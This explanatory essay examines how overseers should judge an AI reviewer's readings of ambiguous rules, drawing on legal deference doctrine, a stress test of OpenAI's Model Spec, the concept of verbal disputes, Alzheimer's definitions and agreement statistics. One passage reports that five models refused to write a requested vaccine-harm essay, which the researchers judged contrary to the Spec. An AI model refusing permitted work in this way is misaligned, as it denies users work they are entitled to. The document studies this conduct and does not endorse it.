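American appeal courts usually decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that this requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. The Court added in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that when the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

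Courts applied another standard to government agencies' readings of statutes. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned a law that required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a piece of equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld this reading using a two-step test. A court should first ask whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court should ask only whether the agency's reading was permissible. The Court explained in a footnote that the reading need not be the only permissible one or the one the court would have chosen, which makes a permissible reading very close to a defensible alternative.

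In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept but limited judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, disagreed with the Department of Veterans Affairs about which service records were "relevant" to his benefits claim. Under the ruling, a judge must use all the ordinary tools of interpretation, including text, structure, history and purpose, before concluding that a regulation is ambiguous. The agency's reading must fall within the range of meanings still open after that analysis. It must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment rather than a convenient argument for the lawsuit.

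Some of this applies to AI review. A rule can be hard to interpret without being ambiguous, so an overseer should read the rest of the rulebook before concluding that it is ambiguous. A reason the AI reviewer gave in every session deserves more weight than one it gave only after the overseer objected.

### What the end of Chevron deference implies

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled Chevron. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means, and that they may not defer to an agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. In the majority's view, even a difficult statute has a single best meaning, and a merely permissible reading isn't good enough. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. When Congress gives an agency discretion, the court determines the limits of that discretion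 and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

The decision does not bind anyone who oversees an AI, but one part of its reasoning applies well here. Leaving a rule unclear does not give someone else the authority to settle it, so the pharmacy did not put the reviewer in charge of defining medical advice by forgetting to define it. When the overseer decides which reading should govern packet doses from now on, the AI's reading should therefore get no special weight, although its reasons may be good. If the pharmacy used the rulebook to instruct the reviewer to use its own judgement about doses, the overseer should check only that the reviewer stayed within that instruction.

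The claim that there is always a single best meaning applies less well to overseeing an AI. Judges must decide the case in front of them and cannot ask Congress what it meant, whereas an overseer can often ask whoever wrote the rule and may learn that they never thought about packet doses.

An overseer can overrule an AI's reading of a rule without finding that the AI made an error. The overseer has to decide which reading will apply in future and, separately, whether the AI's past labels were mistakes. Each decision needs its own standard.

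| Standard | When to overrule | Use in checking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review | The overseer reaches a different answer | Choosing the reading that will apply from now on |
| Clear error | The overseer is firmly convinced that the AI got a fact wrong | Facts the AI could see but the overseer could not, such as a passage hidden for privacy |
| Reasonableness | No careful reader of the rulebook could hold the AI's reading | Deciding whether past labels came from a concept error |

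The overseer may therefore reject the reviewer's boundary under fresh review and still record it as a defensible alternative. The clear-error standard has a narrow use here. Appeal courts defer to trial judges on facts partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, but an overseer normally has the same file as the AI.

### Four checks on a reading

To apply the reasonableness standard, an overseer can compare the AI's reading with the rule's text, examples and purpose, and with past decisions under the rule.

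The AI's reading must first fit the rule's text, which means it must account for every word and not depend on words that aren't there. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* describes a dispute over a line in OpenAI's terms that prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without a professional's involvement. Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop giving medical information. OpenAI's head of health AI said this was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed. Those users had overlooked the word "tailored", which on its face leaves general information out of the ban. But their confusion was understandable, because the line also didn't specify who was forbidden to provide the advice.

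Next, the reading must give the right label for each of the rule's own examples. This test can eliminate some readings, but it seldom leaves only one. Caputo retells Hart's story of a man who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the action alone which parts of it to copy. Examples are most useful when they lie close to the boundary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes choosing such examples for the company's rulebook.

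Past decisions can fill some of the gaps, as precedents do in law. A decision counts for more if someone made it deliberately and gave a reason. Fifty corrections by a hurried overseer may only repeat one habit. A research team at the University of Washington has tried to produce useful precedents. As Caputo describes the project, legal experts discussed how an AI should answer questions from an online legal advice forum and named the details that mattered, such as where the user lived. A language model then wrote new versions of the cases that varied those details, and members of the public judged possible answers to them. The pharmacy could do the same, varying the customer's age or the source of the dose.

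Purpose comes last because, of the four, it is the easiest to restate to fit a preferred reading. It can show that a reading defeats the point of the rule, as with the ambulance, but it is weak grounds for calling a reading an error when the text, examples and past decisions all allow that reading.

To see how the checks work together, suppose the pharmacy's rulebook bans "medical advice" without defining it. Its example of a reply to flag tells a customer to double their blood-pressure tablets, and its example of a reply to pass gives the shop's opening hours. The stated purpose is to have a pharmacist, not the chatbot, decide on a customer's treatment. In May, a manager passed a reply that repeated a cough syrup's drowsiness warning. The manager noted that the chatbot had only read out the label.

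| Reading of "medical advice" | Text | Examples | Past decision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply that tells a person how much of a drug to take (the reviewer's) | Fits | Fits both | Fits the result but sits badly with the manager's reason | Doubtful, since the dose on the packet is already the manufacturer's general guidance |
| A recommendation fitted to a particular customer (the overseer's) | Fits | Fits both | Fits | Fits |
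| Any reply with a drug's name and a number | Fails, because a price is not advice | Misses the blood-pressure reply if it names no drug and gives no figure | Fits the result | Fails |

The third reading is a concept error because it flags prices and can miss the rulebook's only example of medical advice. The overseer's reading is the strongest, so the overseer may well adopt it. The reviewer's reading is weaker but still possible, since the manager's note was about a warning and someone could reasonably think a pharmacy would treat doses more strictly. The reviewer's flag on the packet dose is therefore a defensible alternative, and the question of packet doses remains open until someone with authority decides.

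A definition in the rulebook, or a later page on dosage, could by itself rule out one side's reading. If the manager had approved a reply that read out a dose, the reviewer's reading would conflict with that decision, though the overseer should check that the manager had noticed the dose.

### Three models judge 5,000 replies by one specification

A developer's own rulebook might leave less room for different readings than the pharmacy's short, invented rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had shown in real conversations and had language models write hundreds of thousands of requests that each set two values against each other. In one request,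 a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 (also one of the five) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies. Each judge received the whole Spec, the request and the reply, and decided whether the reply complied, did not comply, or was ambiguous. The researchers counted verdicts of non-compliant or ambiguous as flags.

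Of 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the replies, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%, an average of about 72%. Judges flagging replies at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42.

The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the Spec rather than oversights. In one example, which resembles the packet-dose dispute, a user asked for a full breakdown of "your bank's" method of assessing loan applications, for educational purposes. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's method, then gave a simplified example. The o3 judge called this financial advice without the disclaimer that the Spec's "Avoid regulated advice" section requires. Claude considered the example educational and passed it. Both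 judges had noticed that the reply was a general illustration, but they disagreed about whether a general illustration counts as advice.

Claude was the more lenient judge here, although it flagged the most replies overall, so a difference in general strictness can't explain all the disagreement. But the study doesn't report how many disagreements were interpretive. The requests were also meant to be hard, so the kappa of 0.42 doesn't estimate how often the Spec is unclear in ordinary use.

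### When disagreement points to a fault in the text

The researchers also compared the five OpenAI models' replies with one another. OpenAI had trained all five to follow the same Spec, so training should push them towards similar replies where the Spec is clear. Where it is vague or contradicts itself, the training signal will be inconsistent, and each model will fall back on its other tendencies. If that is right, disagreement among models trained on the same spec helps to locate the parts that are vague or contradictory.

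The results give this some support. By majority vote of the judges, all five replies passed for 76.1% of a random sample of requests, and all five failed for 1.1%. For requests on which the OpenAI models differed strongly, the figures were 17.9% and 5.1%. Among those requests, all five failed for 9.7% of the ones with the most disagreement and 0.7% of the ones with the least. When five quite different replies all break a rulebook, there may be no reply that satisfies it. The researchers found that in some cases helping the user conflicted with the Spec's safety limits, while refusing conflicted with its instruction to assume good intentions.

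But even where the models disagreed most, at least one reply passed about nine times in ten, so a compliant reply was usually possible, and the models that missed it may have misapplied a clear rule. The five models also differed in size and ability. OpenAI lists other reasons, unrelated to faults in the wording, why its models depart from the Spec, including training that lags behind the latest text and lessons that a model generalises in unintended ways.

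The judges add further uncertainty. If one judge's flag is enough to fail a reply, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Only o3 came from the company that wrote the Spec, so some disputes between judges may reflect what three companies taught their models about advice or harm. Counting "ambiguous" as a flag also mixes doubt with disapproval. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a related problem when they asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values. When they allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", models gave one of these at least 48% of the time. That study concerned values, not the reading of rules, but it shows how a forced choice can make an undecided model appear to hold a definite view.

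Some variation is also harmless. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the replies. The researchers attribute this difference to a lack of detail in the Spec, but such gaps in a rulebook may be deliberate.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers thought these refusals went against the Spec's commitment to presenting views from across the spectrum. Whether or not the researchers were right about that case, models with similar training can share a misreading, and counting disagreements will not reveal it.

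When two models disagree, an overseer should ask each one which words of the rulebook it relied on. If they cite different rules, or read the same word in two senses that both fit the passage, the disagreement is more likely due to the text. If one model skipped a clause that answers the question, that model is more likely to be the cause.

### Choosing the reading that shows the rules in their best light

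Hart would let the decision-maker choose within the fringe. Dworkin thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which would leave far fewer defensible alternatives. Caputo compares guiding AI models to guiding judges, because in both cases people try to use written language to control decisions about situations nobody has yet imagined. Caputo likens Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles.

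On this theory, a judge first works out several principles that might decide the case and discards those that don't fit the most important precedents. The judge then checks the rest against the wider body of law. If more than one remains, the judge picks the one that shows the community's laws and decisions in the best light, by the standards of justice and fairness. To fit, a candidate must state a principle that could justify the earlier decisions, as well as match their pattern.

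In the packet dose case, a reviewer would look for the principle that best explains all of the pharmacy's rules and decisions. That principle might be that customers should be able to get the information printed on a product they are holding, while a pharmacist decides anything that depends on their health. This explains the May decision and supports the overseer's boundary. If Dworkin is right, the reviewer could have worked this out, so its flag was a mistake even though the rulebook never mentioned packet doses.

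Caputo describes an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks people in a diverse society will rarely agree on such general principles. Lawyers mostly reason by comparing cases, and they can agree that two cases are alike without sharing a theory of justice. Two pharmacists might likewise agree that reading out a dose is like reading out a warning, even if one cares about customers' freedom and the other about their safety.

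An AI reviewer that reads a rule in its best light would also leave the pharmacy relying on values that it did not choose and could not easily inspect. Caputo describes research by Kundu and colleagues in which a model trained on little more than the principle of doing what is "good for humanity" became quite good at detecting harmful replies. The researchers warned that such a model fills in a vague principle from its training data, in ways that are hard to see before anyone uses it. The pharmacy's reviewer would do the same.

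Comparing cases doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which similarities matter. The packet dose is like the drowsiness warning in that both come from a label, but it is also like the blood-pressure reply in that both tell someone how many tablets to take. Caputo favours combining rules with cases. An overseer is probably safest using principles as a source of arguments about which reading to adopt. If the AI failed to find a principle that nobody had written down, that is weak evidence of a concept error.

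### What current rulebooks say about ambiguity

Developers now tell their models how to handle unclear instructions, and this affects what counts as a misreading. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It also told them to resolve ambiguities by looking to the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation, and to do nothing if two rules of the highest rank conflicted. A reviewer would find that last instruction hard to apply, since "doing nothing" could mean leaving a reply unflagged or holding it back.

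OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing a reorganised version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version tells a model facing an ambiguous request to cover the plausible meanings if it can, and to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and applies the same approach to OpenAI's own instructions.

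This is close to Fuller's position, but it limits how far a reader may pursue a rule's purpose. If a pharmacy's rulebook contained similar instructions, a reviewer that blocked the ambulance reply would have misapplied them, even if the reply fit the definition of medical advice.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to Dworkin's view. Where the document needs interpretation, Claude is meant to choose the reading that makes the document as a whole most coherent, judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Anthropic's broader intentions. The four checks use nearly the same materials, but here the model has to weigh them itself.

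Neither company claims to have removed the fringe of unclear cases. OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs something like case law, and gives ambiguities with several reasonable readings as one reason for revising the text. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers (they illustrate Hart's core) and so do not help with difficult cases.

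Revisions can also create disputes. Under the 2025 Spec, each model had to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. An overseer who reads the new text may therefore correct a model that is accurately applying the old one. Before calling the model's label a concept error, the overseer should check which version each was using.

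## Separating a dispute over words from one over facts or aims

The reviewer's broad reading of "medical advice" and the overseer's narrower one are both consistent with the rulebook. Before anyone chooses between them, the overseer should find out what the two sides still disagree about. They may disagree about what will happen when a chatbot repeats the dose printed on a packet, or about what the pharmacy's rule should achieve. Or they may disagree only about which replies "medical advice" should cover.

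### Restating the dispute without the word

The philosopher William James described people arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk, when the squirrel keeps the tree between them. James answered that the man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), uses the story to introduce verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree about a subject only because they disagree about what a word means.

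James settled the matter with two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore recommends a method that doesn't depend on definitions:

1. Ban the contested word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides disagree about and that forms part of the original dispute. As a rough test, settling the new sentence either way should lead reasonable people to agree on the old one.
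3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal all along.

If we ban the word "murderer" from an argument about a defendant, people may still disagree about whether he used the knife. But in the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that people still dispute once the word "planet" is banned.

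At the pharmacy, the overseer would ban the term "medical advice" and near-synonyms such as "clinical guidance". Both sides agree that the reply gives a number of tablets, that the number came from the packet, and that the chatbot did not consider the customer's health. The overseer then asks each side why the pharmacy should or shouldn't send the reply. Perhaps the reviewer answers that customers who get the dose from a chatbot are less likely to read the warnings on the packet, and the overseer doubts this. That is a disagreement about a fact, which the pharmacy can investigate. Or perhaps they agree about what customers do, but the reviewer's answer puts avoiding lawsuits first and the overseer's puts convenience first. More evidence about customers won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about aims. If neither side can name a difference of either kind, only the word is in dispute,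 and either boundary will do as long as everyone uses the same one.

A language model asked for a reason will usually give one, whether or not that reason affected the label. The overseer can test the reason by changing the case. If the reviewer still flags the reply when the customer has just quoted every warning on the packet, concern that the customer hasn't read the warnings does not explain the flag.

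When both sides have definitions, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own name. "Advice-1" could mean telling a person how much of a drug to take, and "advice-2" a recommendation fitted to a particular customer. The two sides can then check whether they still disagree about any sentence containing the new terms, such as "The chatbot may give advice-1 without a pharmacist."

One side of a verbal dispute can still be wrong. Chalmers imagines that both people in the squirrel argument use "going round" to mean whatever their community means by it, as Burge's patient does with "arthritis", and that the community gives the phrase a single meaning. One of them is then mistaken about the phrase, although both are right about where the man and the squirrel went. Similarly, a reviewer that overlooked a definition in the rulebook would be in a verbal dispute with the overseer but would also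 have made a concept error. The overseer should therefore finish checking the rulebook before calling a dispute verbal.

### The question of what medical advice really is

Two people who agree about advice-1 and advice-2 might still disagree about which of them really is medical advice. Chalmers discusses this kind of disagreement over philosophical terms such as "physicalism", and says it is hard to see what could depend on the answer. If the question is how a community uses the word, we can study its usage, but we won't learn anything more about the thing we were discussing. Suppose a prize pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. Money now depends on the answer, but the judges would reach it by working out what the words mean, because they already know how the man and the squirrel moved.

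This is a good answer for people who only want to understand squirrels. An overseer is more like the prize judge, because under the pharmacy's rule, what happens to a reply depends on whether it counts as "medical advice". Chalmers accepts that verbal disputes can matter in such cases, since the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken a law or a contract, and words such as "torture" affect how people treat whatever they describe. The method shows the overseer what kind of evidence would help, but it doesn't justify dropping the question.

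Failing to restate a dispute without the contested word doesn't prove that the dispute is verbal, either. Chalmers points out that in a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. He thinks this problem is rare in English, but an overseer may come close to it with "harmful", since also banning "damaging", "unsafe" and "bad for people" may leave the two sides with few words to state their disagreement. They can still compare what they would do with particular replies. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, since it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. An overseer should be equally cautious and let both sides try more than once to restate the dispute.

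### Arguing over how to use a word

Two sports fans may agree about a racehorse's speed, training and victories, yet argue about whether it is an athlete. Chalmers's method reveals no dispute about the horse itself, but the fans may still disagree about whether horses should be eligible for an "athlete of the year" award.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. Each person argues for their own use of the word by using it that way. Neither has to discuss the word itself, and they may not notice that they are arguing about how to use it.

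*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) distinguishes such negotiations from disputes about how people already use a word. The pharmacy could face either kind. If the two sides disagree about whether the regulator counts packet doses as medical advice, they can look up the answer. If they disagree about whether the pharmacy's own rule should count them, looking things up may help, but someone will have to decide.

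Chalmers's method shows that two people agree about the reply itself, and the idea of a negotiation explains why they may reasonably keep arguing. An overseer who corrects fifty flags on packet doses may also be negotiating, in effect arguing for a policy, perhaps without realising it and without the authority to set one.

Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. It isn't necessary because two people who use "harmful" the same way can disagree about whether a cruel joke harmed anyone. Nor is it sufficient, since two clerks can argue about how to use "harmful" in a filing system when they only care about finding the files again.

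The objection is less serious for Plunkett and Sundell, because they don't claim that every dispute about values is really a negotiation over words. In their 2013 paper, they don't argue that any particular area of discussion must be analyzed this way. Ten years later, they explain that they have mostly tried to show that a given dispute can plausibly be understood as a negotiation, and have rarely tried to prove that it is one. An overseer therefore can't assume that a dispute about "harmful" is a negotiation. One way to find out is to restate each side's view as a proposal, such as "We should use 'harmful' for replies like this one." If one side answers that this misses the point because the reply will hurt somebody, the overseer should go back to the facts.

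### Two definitions of Alzheimer's disease

Doctors once defined Alzheimer's disease by its symptoms and could confirm it only by examining the brain after death. Scans and laboratory tests can now detect amyloid and tau, the proteins that build up in the brain, in living people, often before symptoms appear. Experts disagree about whether someone with an abnormal test and a normal memory has the disease.

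*Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), written for the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, defines the disease by its biology. One abnormal result on a "Core 1" biomarker test, such as a scan for amyloid plaques or a sufficiently accurate blood test, is enough for a diagnosis. Symptoms are a result of the disease and aren't needed to diagnose it. In this view, people with abnormal tests and no symptoms are at risk of symptoms, but not "at risk for a disease they already have".

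The International Working Group, a rival group of researchers and doctors, replied the same year with *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024), which requires both abnormal biomarkers and a recognised pattern of symptoms, such as a particular kind of memory loss. The group calls most people who have only the biomarkers "asymptomatic at-risk". It reserves a narrow "presymptomatic" class for people who are almost certain to develop symptoms or at very high risk of them. This class includes people with certain rare mutations, people with Down syndrome, and people whose scans show both amyloid and tau in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

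| Person | Alzheimer's Association | International Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms, abnormal amyloid scan | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| Typical symptoms, normal biomarkers | No diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | No diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease |
| No symptoms, abnormal amyloid scan only | Alzheimer's disease | Asymptomatic at risk |
| No symptoms, amyloid and neocortical tau on scans | Alzheimer's disease | Presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease |

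### Two hundred and forty people

The opinion article *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* (Terman, 2026) cites research by Jansen and colleagues that found abnormal amyloid in about 24% of cognitively unimpaired older adults. Of 1,000 such adults, about 240 would have Alzheimer's disease by the Association's definition and almost none by the Working Group's.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the second number is zero. The two definitions then give the same answer for the 760 people with normal amyloid, so the observed agreement is 0.76. The agreement expected by chance is the same:

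0.24 × 0 + 0.76 × 1 = 0.76

kappa = (0.76 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0

This is chance-level agreement, although nobody has misread a scan. If the Working Group's presymptomatic class contained ten of the 240, and we counted those ten as having the disease, kappa would still be only about 0.06. Suppose we instead leave that class empty and add 200 people with typical symptoms and abnormal biomarkers to the original 1,000. These 200 have the disease under both definitions, and kappa rises to about 0.51. Neither group has changed its definition, but the disputed people now make up a smaller share of the total.

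Suppose a hospital uses an AI to sort patients' records without specifying which definition to apply. Using either one throughout would not be a misreading. But if the AI records one unimpaired patient as having Alzheimer's disease and another with the same results as merely at risk, it is misapplying the concept, because neither definition permits both labels. It could also switch definitions within a single letter, by diagnosing a patient from an amyloid scan and then describing the outlook for people who already have dementia.

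The AI may have learned from texts that mix the definitions. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* notes that researchers and doctors use the name inconsistently, sometimes for a set of symptoms, sometimes for symptoms and brain changes together, and sometimes for the biology alone. To find out which definition the AI is using, the overseer should give it cases like those in the table's last two rows, because both definitions give the same answer for the first two. The hospital might also tell the AI to use one definition for research and the other for letters to patients. Switching between them would then be correct.

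### What the two groups still disagree about

If we ban the name "Alzheimer's disease", much of the dispute goes away. Both groups accept that people can have these brain changes without symptoms and that many die before symptoms appear. Alzforum's *'Presymptomatic AD' or 'Asymptomatic at Risk'?* reports that both also advise doctors not to test people without symptoms, but still differ over what to call those who have the biomarkers.

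Clifford Jack, who led the Association's criteria, and Giovanni Frisoni, one of the Working Group's authors, deny in a conference abstract that the differences are "just semantics" (Jack and Frisoni, 2026, in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*). They are right that more than a name is at stake, because at least two disagreements remain when the disputed term is banned.

One disagreement is about what happens to people with abnormal amyloid. Jack and colleagues compare this to a slow-growing cancer that a test detects early, and argue that it will produce symptoms in anyone who lives long enough. Dubois and colleagues accept the comparison for the inherited form of the disease but reject it for the ordinary form. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with abnormal amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk for a man of similar age with normal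 amyloid. They believe the outcome also depends on a person's genes, other damage to the brain, and resilience.

A lifetime risk of 21.9% does not contradict the Association's claim about people who live long enough, because many of the other 78% will die of something else first. But those deaths also make the claim hard to test, since no one can observe what would have happened to those people if they had lived longer. Jack and colleagues point to Down syndrome, in which symptoms begin in the mid-50s on average and one study put the lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. Few people die of unrelated causes at that age, so the comparison partly avoids this problem. However, people with Down syndrome produce too much amyloid throughout their lives, so they may be a poor guide to everyone else.

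The Association's group also examined the donated brains of 123 people who died unimpaired and had moderate or frequent amyloid plaques. In 87% of them, tau tangles were widespread enough to meet pathologists' criteria for intermediate or high Alzheimer's changes. This is good evidence that an abnormal amyloid scan usually indicates more than amyloid. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the Working Group can accept the finding and still hold that the changes alone are not the disease.

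The other disagreement is about aims. Dubois and colleagues fear that under a biological definition, a drug company could win approval by clearing amyloid from the brain without showing that patients benefit. They cite gantenerumab, which at high doses cleared about as much amyloid as the approved drug aducanumab but had no clinical effect. The worry is reasonable, but regulators could adopt the Association's definition and still require evidence that a drug protects people's memory. Both groups could leave out the disease's name and directly debate whether to approve a drug for healthy people based on a scan.

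The dispute is therefore partly over words. It may have lasted so long because the groups have not been clear about what they want a definition to do. *Changing definitions of disease* (van der Molen, Boenink and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sets of diagnostic criteria published between 1984 and 2024. It found that their aims were often unclear and that new versions rarely took into account what the previous ones had achieved. It describes the debate as a stalemate, which is unsurprising if the two sides have not agreed on a purpose for comparing the definitions.

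### Valid categories and useful ones

Robert Kendell, who had worked on the comparison of diagnoses in New York and London, later worked with Assen Jablensky on a way to compare rival categories. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003) calls a category valid if it has a natural boundary. Researchers could show this by finding that few patients fall between the category and its neighbours, or that a more fundamental difference separates them, such as an extra chromosome. A category is useful if it gives doctors worthwhile information about the condition's causes, its likely course or its response to treatment. Kendell and Jablensky concluded that researchers had not shown most psychiatric diagnoses to be valid, but that many were very useful. A category may also be useful for one purpose and not for another.

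Both definitions set the start of the disease partly by choosing a cut-off. The Association's looks more valid because it rests on a change in the brain rather than on memory test scores, but the biomarkers vary continuously, and Jack and colleagues recommend two cut-off points with an uncertain zone between them. The Working Group relies on the same biomarkers and must also decide when forgetfulness becomes impairment, so its boundary is no more natural.

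Usefulness is easier to compare. A label is more useful to a patient if it predicts what will happen, and abnormal amyloid alone predicts fairly little. Dubois and colleagues report that only 17% of unimpaired people in research cohorts with abnormal amyloid alone progressed to mild cognitive impairment within six years. The risk is much higher when tau has spread through the neocortex, and the Working Group has a separate class for those people. But the Association also uses tau to divide the disease into stages, so a doctor who gives a patient both the label and the stage conveys much of the same information.

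Terman reports that two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slow decline in people with early symptoms. In a trial of unimpaired people with abnormal amyloid, solanezumab did not show a benefit on the main cognitive measure. A trial of lecanemab in people without symptoms had not reported its main results when Terman wrote in June 2026. One failed drug is weak evidence against a category, because the failure may be due to the drug itself. If a later drug prevents decline in people without symptoms, the Association's label will become considerably more useful, and Jack and colleagues say they would then change their advice against testing such people.

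The label can also do harm. Terman notes that a diagnosis may cause distress and affect a person's work, finances and insurance. Dubois and colleagues see no benefit in giving one to people who will probably never become impaired. They also refer to a large literature on telling people their amyloid results safely, which involves explaining that abnormal amyloid is not the same as Alzheimer's disease. A doctor who uses the Association's definition can't give that explanation. But Terman concedes that waiting for symptoms may delay help for patients who would benefit from early treatment.

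On this evidence, the Working Group's label seems better for telling an unimpaired patient about a test result. The Association's label seems better for choosing participants in prevention research, where Dubois and colleagues accept that a purely biological definition may be useful.

### Comparing boundaries for "harmful" and "deceptive"

Some of these tests also work for the concepts an AI reviewer applies, but looking for a natural boundary is the least promising. "Harmful" covers wrong doses, insults and leaked addresses, and we have no reason to expect all of them to share an underlying feature that a better instrument could detect. We will mostly have to justify a boundary for "harmful" by its usefulness.

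The label can cause harm here in almost the same way. If the pharmacy treats the doses printed on a packet as harmful to share, some customers won't get information they need, and the pharmacy can count how many give up or ask again.

A close equivalent of response to treatment is whether one remedy works for everything in the category. A link to the leaflet might be enough for a reply that repeats the dose on a packet, but a dose that the chatbot made up needs a pharmacist. A category that contains both is therefore a poor guide to what the pharmacy should do next.

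Testing a boundary by how well it predicts outcomes works only partly here. The pharmacy could ask a sample of customers the next day how many tablets they took, then see which boundary better picks out the replies that led people to exceed the packet dose. But blocked replies have no outcomes, so the pharmacy would have to send some of the disputed ones to learn what they lead to. That may be acceptable for packet doses, but not for a reply that tells someone to double their blood-pressure tablets. Some kinds of harm also involve no later event to check. Suppose the chatbot sends a reply containing a customer's diagnosis to their employer, who deletes it unread. Two overseers agree about everything that happened, but one calls the reply harmful because it exposed the customer's secret, and the other says it did no harm because nothing came of it.

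"Deceptive" raises the same difficulty more often. Suppose a customer asks which painkiller works best, and the pharmacy's chatbot answers, truthfully, that the shop's own brand sells best. One overseer calls a reply deceptive only if it contains a false statement, and another whenever it leads people to believe something false. If the pharmacy surveyed customers and found that four in ten now think the shop's brand works better, both overseers could accept that figure without changing their labels. Doctors can follow a patient with abnormal amyloid to see whether dementia develops, but nothing that happens to the customer later will show which overseer has the right concept of deception. The pharmacy has to choose a definition based on what it wants the label to do. The first is enough to catch errors in the chatbot's product information, but the pharmacy needs the second if it wants customers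 to come away with true beliefs.

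## Measuring agreement when more than one answer is acceptable

The checks so far work on one disputed label at a time. A pharmacy's AI reviewer might disagree with its overseers about thousands of replies a month, too many to restate each dispute without the words "medical advice". The pharmacy needs statistics to decide which disagreements to read. Kappa is a poor guide because it counts every mismatch as a failure, even when a careful person could have given the reply either label.

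### Raters who would accept either answer

AI developers have the same problem when they use one language model to rate the output of another. They usually test such an AI judge by counting how often it matches the most common human rating, known as the "gold label". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this method performs when one rater could reasonably give the same item more than one rating, a condition called rating indeterminacy.

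Suppose a pharmacist reads the reply about the ibuprofen packet, along with a rulebook that contains only the words "medical advice". Her response set, meaning all the ratings she considers reasonable, contains both "yes, this is medical advice" and "no". But she can tick only one box on the form, a format that researchers call forced choice. If she ticks "no", her record looks the same as that of a colleague who thinks "yes" would be absurd.

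Guerdan and colleagues describe the step from response sets to ticked boxes with a matrix. Each column is a response set, and each entry is the chance that a rater with that response set ticks the answer in that row. For a yes-or-no item, the only unknown entry is f, the chance that someone who accepts both answers ticks "yes":

| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
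| Ticks yes | 1 | 0 | f |
| Ticks no | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

Take an item on which 20% of raters accept only "yes", 50% accept only "no", and 30% accept both. Multiplying the matrix by these shares gives the votes:

share ticking yes = 0.2 + 0.3f

share ticking no = 0.5 + 0.3(1 − f)

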